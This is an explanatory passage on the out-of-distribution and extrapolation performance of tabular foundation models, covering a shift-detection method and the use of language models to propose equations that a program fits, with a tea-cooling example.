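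*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three real datasets. In one, the models had to predict which Americans in the South voted, using examples from outside the South. The other two concerned loan repayments and lead in children's blood. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

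Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, with the largest losses on the blood data, where the examples and queries differed in household poverty. Models that did better on ordinary queries generally did better on shifted ones. Loza and colleagues conclude that all the models got worse, though their breakdown includes a few small improvements. Their comparison of models pretrained on real and artificial data is unreliable because they count TabPFN as pretrained on real data, while Hoo and colleagues say its second version was pretrained entirely on artificial data. All three tasks have yes-or-no answers, so none tests output extrapolation.

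The losses were modest, but a user doesn't know in advance whether a new batch of cases will be one of the bad ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a warning signal that needs no correct answers for the new cases:

1. Set aside a few labelled cases of the familiar kind as an anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions on the new batch.
3. Briefly train the last part of the model to keep the anchor right while contradicting its own predictions on the new batch.
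4. Measure the error on the anchor afterwards.

If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, the two goals conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the new cases differ, the model can change its answers on them without disturbing the anchor, so the anchor error is lower. The method raises an alarm when the error is lower than in 95% of trial runs on familiar batches.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 14 shifts, seven of which clearly reduced accuracy. With TabICL, a rival of TabPFN, it caught at least 99% of the bad batches in six of those seven shifts and 71% in the other. With TabPFN v2.5, it caught only 19% and 46% in two of them. It also raised false alarms more than half the time on three of the seven harmless shifts with TabICL and on four with TabPFN, so a laboratory would get warnings about many batches that the model handles well.

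The tests covered only classification, and the method cannot detect a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs. For numerical predictions, as in the yield-strength tests, repeated answers are a clearer warning sign, especially when they are close to the largest value in the examples.

### Asking for an equation instead of a number

A language model can propose the form of an equation from a description of the data, and a program can fit the constants. If the fit is poor, the model revises the form. The program then calculates the answer for the query from the fitted equation, so the model doesn't have to predict the value itself. Symbolic regression also automates the search for a form, but it doesn't use a description of the data.

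The choice of form matters most outside the range of the data. The cup of tea in the earlier example was at 80, 50 and 35 °C after 0, 10 and 20 minutes. The next table shows the predictions of three forms fitted to these temperatures.

| Form | Fits the three readings | After 30 minutes | After 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Roughly | 10 °C | −12.5 °C |
| Quadratic | Exactly | 35 °C | 50 °C |
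| Cooling law | Exactly | 27.5 °C | 23.8 °C |

The data cannot distinguish the quadratic from the cooling law, but anyone who knows that the numbers describe tea can reject a curve in which the tea warms up again. A language model can add this kind of knowledge to a fitting program. The program does the arithmetic, which language models do unreliably, and it combines many columns without losing accuracy as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it answered directly. The result can also be inspected, and it does not change when someone reorders the examples.

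Evidence for this division of labour is mostly indirect. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, formulas scored 76.1% and direct answers 39.2%, but a search program wrote the formulas, while the language model only had to give numbers. The researchers did not ask the same model to do both. A fitted quadratic scored 38.0%, almost level with GPT-OSS-120B, and had a far better R², so any language model should have to beat a simple formula in this kind of test.

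When language models wrote equations for altered scientific laws, they usually found the published part and missed the new term. Missing a term is especially harmful in extrapolation. If the true relation is y = x² + 0.01x⁴, the formula y = x² is within 9% of it up to x = 3, and the difference might pass for measurement error. At x = 10, the formula gives 100 instead of 200.

A good fit to the examples is therefore a poor reason to trust a formula beyond their range. The design of TabularMath suggests a better check. Any laboratory can hide the highest fifth of its own measurements, fit the formula to the rest and see whether it predicts the hidden ones. The same check works for TabPFN and for a language model that answers directly.
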